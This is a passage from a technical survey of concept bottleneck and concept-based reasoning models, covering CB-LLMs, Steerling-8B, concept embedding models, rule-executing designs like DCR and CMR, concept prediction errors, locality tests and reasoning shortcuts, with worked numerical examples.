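CBM-Suite also includes a way to check a concept list before any training. For each image, it takes the 100 most similar concepts, converts their similarity scores into shares that add up to 1, and computes the entropy of those shares. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out. The maximum is ln 100 ≈ 4.61, when all 100 shares are equal.

| Concept list | ImageNet, 100 classes | Birds | Scenes |
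| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made for the task | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random letters | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The relevant list has the lowest entropy in every column. But the expert attributes for birds, which nearly determine the species, score only slightly better than the Roman law list. Entropy reflects how selectively one vision-language model responds to the concept names, and it can't show whether the list is complete.

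Tapli and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare a model's accuracy with relevant and irrelevant concepts. De Santis and colleagues did this for their own method on the bird dataset. Real concepts were clearly better than random words when three to five concepts accounted for most of a decision, but the advantage largely disappeared with ten or more. A long explanation is therefore weaker evidence than a short one that the named concepts matter.

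### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Text has no fixed set of visible parts, and a model that writes must choose each token (a word or word piece) from tens of thousands. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024; presented at the ICLR conference in 2025) introduces CB-LLMs, which have concept layers for both classifying and generating text.

#### Classifying text

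The classifier takes five steps to build:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a class other than the text's true one.
4. A pretrained language model and a new concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
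5. A sparse linear layer predicts the class from the concepts, after a ReLU has removed negative scores.

Sun and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary fine-tuned model on film reviews (SST2), restaurant and shop reviews (Yelp), news (AG News) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia):

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
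| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The correction closes most of the gap, but it uses each text's correct class to set its concept labels. If ChatGPT listed "match results" for sports news, a business article about a football club gets a zero for that concept even if it reports a score. The concept then partly means "sports news", the same weakness De Santis and colleagues found in VLG-CBM. The figures without the correction are better evidence of what the concepts themselves can predict.

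Crowdworkers rated how well each corrected concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most. The average was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a model whose concept labels came from a language model. Sun and colleagues also switched off the concept "overpriced" in the Yelp model, which changed its predictions for 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate model classified 79 percent of those reviews as complaining about prices.

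#### Generating text

A short list of concepts can't determine the next word, so the version that generates text places a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer. A final linear layer computes every token's score from both layers. However, the unnamed units could also learn the concepts, in which case changing a named concept would have little effect on the text.

Sun and colleagues counter this with adversarial training. They train a small classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed units, while training those units to make its predictions uniform. If the classifier does no better than chance, the unnamed units contain no information about the concepts that a linear classifier can find.

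To test the control this gives, they set one concept to 100 and the others to zero, generated text without a prompt and had another model judge whether it belonged to the chosen class:

| Dataset | Classes | With adversarial training | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| AG News | 4 | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 76% | 21% |

The control sometimes makes the text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, was 13.0 on Yelp, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model, but slightly lower than the ordinary model's on DBpedia. The concepts in these tests were the datasets' own class labels, so a model had at most 14 of them, and nearly everything else about the wording depended on the unnamed units. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises CB-LLMs for remaining tied to particular tasks and needing an outside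 language model to supply the concepts.

#### Thirty-three thousand concepts

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model for general use, in February 2026. It fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of always predicting the next one. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) first had to create a concept list large enough for ordinary text. They extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a model to label some 11 billion passages.

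A label applies to a whole passage, but the network scores concepts token by token. Training therefore combines the token scores k_t into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

k_passage = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t).

Token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give a passage score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. One high token score is enough to make the passage score high, so the network can learn where in the passage the concept occurs without a label for each token.

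The concept module splits the network's last hidden state h into three parts: k̂, the sum of the named concepts' vectors weighted by their scores; û, the same for a larger set of concepts without names; and a remainder ε. The score of a token y, whose output weights are W_y, is then

k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

A token's score of 4.0 might include 2.5 from named concepts, 1.2 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the remainder, ε. Madsen and colleagues point out that this division is exact, but that is because ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. Nothing forces information through the named concepts. Randomly removing ε during training only discourages the network from relying on it, and the unnamed concepts remain available throughout. The module therefore shows how much of a token's score came from named concepts, which may be very little,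 more than it acts as a bottleneck.

Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the penalty for adding the module did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), suggests that steering concepts directly could replace thousands of examples used in safety training.

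Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the names suit the concepts. People saw the words most associated with a concept and rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Machine-written names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts. People gave only 205 ratings of machine-written names, so no one has checked the names of most of the 33,000 concepts.

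## Concept embeddings and networks that execute their rules

The models so far have two defects. First, when the concept list is incomplete, one number per concept leaves out information needed to predict the answer. The remedy is to pass the label predictor more than the concept scores. Second, a rule extracted from a trained network only approximates that network. On the intensive care task, even the most faithful LEN rules gave a different answer from their network for about 12 percent of patients. The remedy is to compute the answer with the rule itself.

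### Side channels

A *side channel* is a path by which information reaches the label predictor without passing through named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga writes such a model as

ŷ = f(ĉ, ψ(x)),

where ĉ holds the concept scores and ψ(x) holds other numbers that the network computes from the input. In a hybrid bottleneck, ψ(x) is a set of unnamed units beside the named ones. Another version, the hybrid post-hoc model, computes a readable score from the concepts and adds a correction from the side channel.

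Side channels recover accuracy but can make corrections ineffective. Suppose an ordinary bottleneck identifies dune starlings by σ(6c − 3), where c is the score for "black wing". If the encoder wrongly scores a black wing at 0.1, the model predicts an 8 percent chance of a dune starling, and correcting the score to 1 raises this to 95 percent. Now suppose we add a side channel, an unnamed unit z that responds to the same dark feathers, and the trained model uses σ(c + 6z − 3). With c and z both at 0.1, the prediction is 9 percent, and the same correction raises it only to 20 percent because z stays at 0.1. Training can produce this model because the loss does not favour the named unit over the unnamed one.

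Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, observed this on photographs of birds and celebrities. Their hybrid models were accurate without corrections, but corrections hardly changed their accuracy. After several corrections, the hybrids were less accurate than ordinary bottleneck models, which had started out worse.

#### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They run the model once normally and once with ψ(x) replaced by a value that is the same for every input, such as its average over the training data, so that only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer.

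The score measures which information the label predictor uses, rather than which information is available to it. If the predictor gives the concepts a weight of zero, a side channel can determine every answer even when it contains no information that the concepts lack. A completeness test would not detect this problem, although nobody could tell from the model how the concepts matter.

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks: predicting attributes such as "young" from other attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and adding two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on addition, where the digits determine the sum. The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the two runs. With this penalty, models whose label predictor was a neural network learned to add digits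 accurately without their side channels. The penalty also made corrections more effective.

The penalty can lower accuracy only slightly. On CelebA, a model with a linear label predictor was 84.75 percent accurate with the penalty and 84.94 percent accurate without it. For predictions of "young", the penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

On the sums, however, linear models were either accurate and wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. In the dune starling example, a linear layer cannot compute an "exclusive or" from "black wing" and "hooked bill" alone. But if the side channel supplies one unit for "black wing without hooked bill" and another for "hooked bill without black wing", the layer only has to add them. Although the two concepts are complete, the reasoning then happens in the side channel, which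 nobody can read. Choosing a linear layer for transparency may therefore make the model less transparent.

### Two vectors for each concept

Concept Embedding Models (CEMs) attach the extra information to the concepts themselves. A *concept embedding* is a vector that represents one concept inside the network. The model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues computes it as follows:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a list of numbers h.
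2. For each concept i, two small layers turn h into two vectors, ĉᵢ⁺ for "present" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "absent".
3. A scoring layer, shared by all concepts, reads both vectors and predicts the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present.
4. The model mixes the vectors in that proportion: ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)ĉᵢ⁻.
5. A linear label predictor computes the answer from all the mixed vectors.

With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. The model learns concepts and labels jointly, with the concept loss applied to the probabilities.

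If the two vectors for "black wing" are (2, 1) and (−1, 3) and the model gives the concept a probability of 0.1, the mixture is 0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (−1, 3) = (−0.7, 2.8). A person who sees that the wing is black sets the probability to 1, and the label predictor receives (2, 1) instead. This correction replaces everything the model passes on for that concept, which a correction in the hybrid model could not do.

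A label predictor trained only on mixtures may perform poorly when given a pure vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore correct each concept at random during training, replacing p̂ᵢ with the true value with probability 0.25. After a correction, the label loss adjusts only the vector for the concept's true state. This training made later corrections more effective in CEMs but not in the other designs they tried.

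The gains in 2022 were largest where the concepts were incomplete. In a synthetic task called Dot, each of two concepts records whether an arrow points roughly the same way as a reference arrow, and the model must predict whether the two arrows point roughly the same way. An arrow can rotate through 180 degrees without changing its concept, so the concepts don't determine the answer. CEMs beat models with one number per concept by up to 45 percentage points. In a CelebA task with six concepts and 256 classes, they beat a network trained without concepts by 5 points. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so a hard bottleneck could predict at most 64 of those classes.

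CEMs also withstood a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottlenecks did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the vector for the wrong state carries information about the answer. In their pictures of the vectors for "white wings", photographs of the same species lie close together, which supports this. A user sees a single probability for white wings, while the label predictor receives sixteen numbers that also reflect the species. The section on leakage covers whether this extra information does harm.

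According to the 2022 paper, all the information in a CEM flows through concepts. Debot and Marra instead class both vectors as a side channel, because only the probability has a meaning checked against labels. Their test seems the better guide. When they fixed the vectors so that only the probabilities varied between photographs, CEMs trained for accuracy alone had low independence scores too.

### A rule for every example

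The individual numbers in concept vectors have no names, so a linear layer over 1,792 of them does not explain its predictions. The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), from *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), keeps the vectors but uses them only to determine a rule. It then evaluates that rule on the concept scores to produce its answer.

For each class, two small networks read each concept's vector. One returns the concept's *polarity* φ, which is near 1 if the rule should contain the concept and near 0 if the rule should contain the concept's negation. The other returns its *relevance* ψ, which is near 0 if the rule should leave the concept out. The rule is a single AND over the relevant concepts.

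Evaluating it on scores such as 0.8 requires fuzzy logic, which extends the connectives to values between 0 and 1. DCR uses the Gödel version, in which a AND b is the smaller value, a OR b is the larger, and NOT a is 1 − a. With c for the concept score, the calculation has three steps:

- agreement with the polarity: ℓ = min{max(1 − φ, c), max(1 − c, φ)}
- allowance for relevance: r = max(1 − ψ, ℓ)
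- answer: ŷ = the smallest r of any concept.

Take a male dune starling:

| Concept | Score c | Polarity φ | Relevance ψ | ℓ | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| black wing | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| hooked bill | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| grey legs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

For "hooked bill", ℓ is min{max(0.9, 0.2), max(0.8, 0.1)} = 0.8. The low relevance of "grey legs" raises its value from 0.6 to 0.9, so it does not lower the answer. The answer is min(0.9, 0.8, 0.9) = 0.8, and rounding the polarities and relevances gives the rule black wing ∧ ¬hooked bill. For a female, the rule would be ¬black wing ∧ hooked bill.

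The model makes its predictions with the fuzzy calculation itself, so there is no gap of the kind that LEN fidelity scores measure. The rounded rule that a person reads is still an approximation, but in the cases Barbiero and colleagues checked, it gave a different label at most 0.02 percent of the time.

The effect of a correction is less predictable than the table suggests. Under the rule above, changing "hooked bill" to 1 lowers the answer to 0.2. But if the embeddings come from a CEM, the correction also swaps the vector for "hooked bill". The two networks compute polarity and relevance from that vector, so the rule itself may change.

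#### Evidence from the digit sums

On the digit sums, DCR had no labels for the individual digits and no rules of arithmetic. It reached 97.4 percent accuracy, compared with 97.2 to 98.0 percent for four systems that started with the rules. People had to work out afterwards which of its unnamed concepts stood for which digit. Barbiero and colleagues then collected the rules it had used on 10,000 training pairs. All were correct except one, which gave 8 as the sum of 3 and 6. The model had used that rule once.

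The rules printed for a synthetic task with three concepts are less reassuring. They contain all three concepts, although the answer depends on the hidden numbers behind only two. This is probably because of a setting that controls how many concepts count as relevant. Barbiero and colleagues set it to 100, and with so few concepts, their formula counts every one as relevant at that value.

In a CelebA experiment, DCR was trained on the three most frequent attributes and tested on the third, fourth and fifth. Decision trees and logistic regression on the concept scores did little better than chance, while DCR still predicted well because the concept vectors held more information than the scores. This is a strength if accuracy is the aim, but it also suggests that much of the prediction came from the vectors, since most of the concepts in the rules were new at test time.

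DCR has no rule for a class until it has processed examples. Joining with OR the rules it produces for the training data gives an overview, but a new photograph can produce a rule that nobody has read. Barbiero and colleagues list this as one of DCR's main limitations.

### A stored set of rules

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), introduced in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), uses only rules that people can read in advance. It learns a rulebook with a fixed number of rules for each class. In each rule, every concept is positive, negative or irrelevant. A neural network called the selector takes the image as input and assigns each rule a probability. The model evaluates every rule on the concept scores and weights the results by these probabilities.

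Suppose the rulebook for dune starlings contains the rules black wing ∧ ¬hooked bill and ¬black wing ∧ hooked bill, and a bird scores 0.9 for black wing and 0.2 for hooked bill. CMR multiplies the values in each rule, whereas DCR takes their minimum, so in CMR the first rule gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the selector assigns the rules weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the final score is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.65.

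Debot and colleagues compared CMR with earlier designs, using rounded concepts throughout. The table gives the percentage of examples on which each model got every answer right. The second column shows results without the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, and the last column shows results on a set of restaurant reviews.

| Model | Digit sums | Without 0 and 1 | CelebA | Reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
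| Bottleneck with a neural label predictor | 97.4 | 72.5 | 50.3 | 83.7 |
| CEM | 92.4 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| DCR | 90.7 | 92.2 | 35.7 | 67.3 |
| CMR | 97.3 | 94.7 | 63.2 | 85.1 |
| Network without concepts | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 88.7 |

Removing two digits lowered the bottleneck's score by 25 points but had almost no effect on the other concept models. For CMR, the missing information must have come through the selector.

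A fixed rulebook lets people check the model's behaviour before using it. In one CelebA rulebook, every rule for "wavy hair" that can be true contains "not bald", so a program can prove that the model never predicts wavy hair when it detects baldness, whichever rule the selector picks. People can also add rules during training. Debot and colleagues made a rulebook too small for all the digit sums, then added some correct rules by hand. The model learned to use them, and its own faulty rules became correct.

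These proofs work in one direction only. The starling rulebook guarantees that any bird the model accepts has exactly one of the two features, but not that the model accepts every such bird. The model rejects a male that satisfies the first rule if the selector favours the second.

For the same reason, editing the rules is weak protection against bias. Debot and colleagues suggest making a concept irrelevant in every rule to prevent unfair treatment. But the selector still receives the whole image, so it can use a person's apparent gender to choose between the rules.

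### The choice of rule

How much could a selector do by itself? Debot and colleagues prove that it could do everything. Three rules are enough:

- an empty rule, which is always true
- a rule that requires every concept to be present
- a rule that requires every concept to be absent.

The selector picks the empty rule to answer yes. It picks the second rule to answer no if any concept is absent, and the third if all are present. The model can then match any network's answers using any concepts, including meaningless ones, and each answer follows exactly from a readable rule. Debot and colleagues present this as proof that CMR need not lose accuracy, but concede that with these rules the selector's choice would simply be a proxy for the answer.

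To discourage the selector from accepting examples with an empty rule, in which every concept is irrelevant, the training loss includes a term that favours rules resembling the examples they accept. Each concept scores 1 if its role in the rule matches the example, 0.5 if it is irrelevant and 0 if it contradicts the example, and the term multiplies these scores. With twelve concepts, the empty rule gets 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0002, while a rule that matches throughout gets 1. The term does not apply to examples whose true answer is no, so the selector may pick any rule that rejects them.

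Debot and Marra, two of CMR's designers, have since pressed the objection further. They consider an example with five concepts, all present, for which DCR produces a rule that requires all five. A rule that required two of them, or one, or none, would have given the same answer, and the user has no way of knowing why the model produced this one. In their view, a rule that comes from a neural network is a side channel even though it is written in logic. On the digit sums, DCR and CMR could each be accurate or independent of their side channels, but not both.

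CMR did better when Debot and Marra supplied most of its rules from a decision tree trained on the true digits. With the selector switched off, the model joins all its rules with OR, and it was almost perfectly accurate. This version is an ordinary rule in disjunctive normal form on top of a concept encoder, which works here because the digits determine the sum.

#### The designers' reply

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) defends this division of labour, calling it "neural generation, interpretable execution". The paper counts a system as interpretable to a user if the user can interact with it and correctly forecast its outputs. Testing this directly for n yes-or-no variables means checking 2ⁿ cases, so the paper proposes checking one step at a time. A user can understand how an answer follows from the concepts without understanding how the encoder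 found them.

Their example is a thermostat with 365 knobs. Only one knob works each day, and a light shows which one. The owner needs to understand only that knob, but the thermostat keeps all its settings. The lit knob corresponds to the rule that a network selects for one photograph.

The reply works for a user who already has the rule and wants to know what would happen if a concept were different. In CMR, the selector takes the image as input, not the concept scores, so correcting a concept doesn't change which rule is selected, and the user can predict the correction's effect. The reply is weaker for DCR, where a correction can change the rule itself. It fails for a new photograph, because the user can't predict which rule will apply. The comparison with the concept encoder is also imperfect. Anyone can check whether a bird's wing is black by looking at it, but looking can't show whether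 a rule with five concepts was a better choice than one with two.

Later theoretical work makes the reply's conditions stricter. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proves that a user can verify interpretability in a bounded number of steps only if, among other things, the concepts form a lossless representation. Designers add side channels precisely when their concepts are not lossless. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) requires a single human model whose results match the machine's for every input. Readable rules for individual photographs meet that standard only if the person can also predict the selection.

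#### Newer designs

Some successors execute rules in more of the model. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) predicts a few concepts from the image and uses stored rules to derive the others from them. For example, it might derive "bird of prey" from "hooked bill" and "talons". This makes part of the concept encoder readable too, but a neural network still selects each rule, using the concepts already derived and an embedding of the image.

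*CLMN* (2025) brings DCR's polarity and relevance networks to language models. The paper acknowledges that using the rule layer directly as the classifier would perform badly, because the rules do not make full use of the text's features. If something other than the rule layer produces the answer, the rules are again explanations whose fidelity needs to be measured.

*LogicCBMs* (2025) places trainable fuzzy logic gates between the concepts and the classes instead of using a neural selector. Every image passes through the same gates, which can express combinations of concepts that a linear layer cannot. Without a side channel, such a model still depends on a complete concept list.

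*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) replaces the selector with a formula. It starts from a set of rules, exactly one of which is true for any combination of concepts. The formula scores each rule by combining the outputs of the label and concept predictors with measurements of how reliable those predictors are. If the predictor for "hooked bill" is often wrong, its output counts for less. A user can recompute the scores to see why one rule scored highest. The scores add up to 1, but they are not the probabilities that each rule is the right one, because rules with different numbers of concepts draw on different evidence.

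## What happens when concepts are predicted wrongly

A network that computes its answer with a readable rule still applies that rule to predicted concepts. If the encoder misses a hooked bill, the rule black wing ∧ ¬hooked bill can accept a bird it should reject, and the explanation looks the same as one for a correct answer.

Small error rates compound when a rule depends on many concepts. If a rule joins ten concepts with AND, and the encoder is right about each 97 percent of the time with independent errors, all ten are right 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74 percent of the time. The independent and sequential bird models of Koh and colleagues predict 112 concepts with an average accuracy of 96.6 percent. If their errors were independent, all 112 concepts would be right for only 0.966¹¹² ≈ 2 percent of photographs, yet the models identify the species in about 76 percent. On photographs with swapped backgrounds,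 the concept error is 7 percent. With independent errors, all the concepts would be right for only 0.03 percent of these photographs, but the models still identify about half the birds.

### Why most answers survive

When concepts are redundant, the label can be right even if some concepts are predicted wrongly. Suppose two species differ in nine concepts, and the label predictor chooses the species that matches more of them. It chooses the wrong species only if the encoder gets at least five of the nine wrong. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 3.4 percent, that happens about once in 200,000 photographs. A rule that required all nine to match would fail 27 percent of the time.

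The bird models misidentify a quarter of the birds, though by that calculation they should almost never fail. One reason is that some species differ in only a few concepts. The errors probably also cluster in certain photographs. An error rate of 3.4 percent means an average of 3.8 wrong concepts per photograph, but the average would be the same if 76 percent of photographs had no errors and the other 24 percent had about 16 each.

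Assigning concept labels by species makes such clusters of errors more likely, because an encoder that mistakes a gull for a tern tends to predict all of the tern's attributes. The predicted concepts then fully satisfy the rule for terns and look consistent with one another. The resulting explanation is faithful to the label predictor, but it describes a tern when the image shows a gull.

An AND rule mostly errs by rejecting true members of the class, since one missed concept is enough. Short AND rules make this error less often. With four concepts at 97 percent accuracy each, all four are right 89 percent of the time. An AND rule accepts a bird that lacks two of the required concepts only if the encoder is wrong about both, which at a 3 percent error rate for each happens about once in 1,100 cases. An OR rule mostly errs by accepting birds outside the class, because one falsely detected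 concept makes it true.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes an encoder makes. Suppose 10 percent of photographs show a concept, and the encoder detects it in 80 percent of those and correctly reports its absence in 99 percent of the rest. Its accuracy is 97.1 percent. But if the misses are independent, an AND of three such concepts finds only 0.8³ ≈ 51 percent of the photographs that show all three. Balanced accuracy, the mean of those two rates, is 89.5 percent and makes this weakness easier to see. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 89.9 percent for an ordinary bottleneck model on CUB.

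### A score that crosses the threshold

Suppose a species has four typical concepts. One label predictor rounds the scores and requires all four concepts. Another computes a weighted sum, σ(4(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) − 10). Three of the scores are 0.9, and the fourth varies:

| Fourth score | Rounded rule | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | yes | 99.2% |
| 0.51 | yes | 94.5% |
| 0.49 | no | 94.0% |
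| 0.01 | no | 69.8% |

A drop in a concept's score from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the rule's answer but lowers the weighted sum by only half a point, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.51, which is 24 times as large, leaves the rule's answer unchanged. The weighted sum is the better choice if the low score is a mistake. But if the bird really lacks the fourth concept and belongs to a similar species, the rule correctly rejects it, while the weighted sum still assigns a 70 percent probability to the wrong species.

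A Logic Explained Network may receive the unrounded concept scores, while the rule extracted from it uses rounded ones. When a score crosses the rounding threshold, the network's answer may therefore barely change while the rule's answer switches from yes to no.

Fuzzy rules avoid the jump, but their output depends on which fuzzy logic they use. If ten required concepts each score 0.93, a rule that takes the smallest value, as the Deep Concept Reasoner does, gives 0.93. A rule that multiplies the values, as the Concept-based Memory Reasoner does, gives 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48, which rounds to false even though all ten concepts were detected confidently.

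### Correct scores from the wrong part of the picture

Low concept accuracy shows that an encoder is often wrong, and a person can correct its scores. But an encoder can predict "black tail" correctly without using the tail, and concept accuracy won't reveal this. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model that relies on accidental correlations can have high concept accuracy if the test data contain the same correlations.

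In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made heat maps for individual bird concepts that the models had predicted correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" did not pick out the leg. Joint and independent training gave similar results, so the influence of the species loss in joint training cannot fully explain them. This evidence is fairly weak because, as Margeloiu and colleagues note, existing heat-map methods may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks.

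Covering part of the picture is a more direct test. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out one body part at a time and measured how far each concept score moved. If an encoder uses the named part, covering it should matter much more than covering another part. The table gives the average change for birds, for everyday photographs whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, and for artificial pictures of triangles and squares:

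| Model | Pictures | Named part covered | Unrelated part covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bottleneck | birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free | birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embeddings | birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | everyday objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Concept embeddings | shapes | 0.380 | 0.355 |

Which part of the bird the researchers covered made almost no difference. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour correctly with the tail blacked out, presumably from the head and body. Results were similar with patches in an average colour, which are less unusual in a photograph than black ones and so less likely to disturb the scores by themselves.

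Results on the pictures of shapes show that an ordinary encoder can learn to use the right part of a picture. In those pictures, the shape on the left carries no information about the shape on the right, so using other parts of the picture does not improve the encoder's predictions. Raman and colleagues could still move the scores of a seven-layer encoder across almost their whole range by deliberately searching for the most damaging change outside the relevant area. Shallower encoders were less vulnerable to this attack. Stopping the training early, penalising large weights and training on such attacks all failed to solve the problem without lowering accuracy.

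Raman and colleagues consider concept embedding models promising because they resisted these attacks somewhat better. But in the masking tests on shapes, covering the wrong shape changed the scores nearly as much as covering the right one, which is evidence against this view.

#### What the labels teach about hidden parts

Correlated concepts make it possible to predict a body part without seeing it. Raman and colleagues give a bound on the error. Suppose an encoder knows some concepts perfectly, and s of them can serve as clues to another. Each clue is present with probability at least β, and when it is present, it gives the right value with probability at least 1 − α. Some predictor that uses only the clues then has an error of at most

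α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues, α = 0.02 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.05, so an encoder could be about 95 percent accurate on tail colour without using the tail.

Species-level labels reward an encoder for inferring concepts from the species. Suppose the tail is out of view in a set of training photographs, and 20 percent of them are labelled "black tail". An encoder that uses only the tail can do no better than give every photograph a score of 0.2, for an average cross-entropy of 0.50. An encoder that recognises a crow by its head can score crows near 1 and gulls near 0, which brings its loss close to zero. When the voted label contradicts what is in view, as with a brown-winged female dune starling labelled "black wing", the encoder can match the label only by recognising the species.

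A birdwatcher who sees a crow's head assumes that its tail is black, and is nearly always right. A concept encoder may make the same inference, which becomes a problem when someone treats the predicted concept as evidence for the label. The rule "black tail ∧ black bill → crow" suggests that the tail helped to identify the bird, but the encoder may have recognised a crow first and predicted a black tail from that. The rule would still be faithful to the label predictor, and the tail would still be black, but the explanation would reverse the order in which the network worked. For a crow with a white tail, the network might give the same answer and the same explanation.

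Better data can help. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that bottleneck models learn to use the relevant parts of an image if the concept labels are accurate and the concepts don't always occur together. This agrees with the results for shapes. Raman and colleagues also found that training on more combinations of concepts made the scores more consistent between pictures with the same true value, for all three kinds of picture.

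### Concepts that come to mean something else

All the encoders in the masking and heat-map tests had concept labels of some kind. Some networks have only the final answers and a fixed rule, so the encoder learns to output whatever concepts make the rule give those answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

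Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a small example with handwritten digits. The encoder assigns a value to each picture of a digit, and the rule adds the two values. There are two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. Two of the possible assignments are:

| Digit in the picture | Intended value | Shortcut |
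| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shortcut gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both sums are correct even though all four digits are wrong. The training loss is therefore the same as for the intended assignment. The fault appears only when the network is given a new pair, such as a 4 and a 3, which it classifies as 3 and 1, and outputs 4 instead of 7.

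The explanation "9 = 3 + 6" has perfect fidelity because the network did add 3 and 6, and the arithmetic is correct. But the picture does not show a 3 and a 6, and neither a fidelity score nor task accuracy on similar data would reveal that error.

A driving example shows why this matters when the answers are right. Suppose a car's network follows the rule

stop ↔ pedestrian ∨ red light.

If the encoder confuses pedestrians with red lights, the car still stops for both, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. If someone then reuses the encoder in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows the ambulance to pass red lights in an emergency, it would drive on even with a pedestrian in the road.

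#### How often it happens

Networks can learn shortcuts even when the training data are complete. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on every combination of two digits, using three methods of combining a network with a rule. They kept 30 networks per method that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Between 83 and 100 percent of these had learned a shortcut. An encoder that processes both digits together can output any pair with the right sum, such as 9 and 0 whenever the answer is 9. When the researchers used one encoder to process each digit separately, none of the networks learned a shortcut.

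Processing the digits separately was not enough when the training data lacked some pairs. In another test, the data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The encoder could swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. For example, 12 is both 4 + 8 and 5 + 7. The networks' F1 scores were between 85 and 99 percent for the sums but at most 0.3 percent for the digits. Random guessing would get about a tenth of the digits right, so scores this low indicate that the networks swapped digits systematically.

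On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, the F1 score was 71 percent for actions and 39 percent for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 61 percent but lowered the action score to 68 percent. The labels did not help with left turns, because annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

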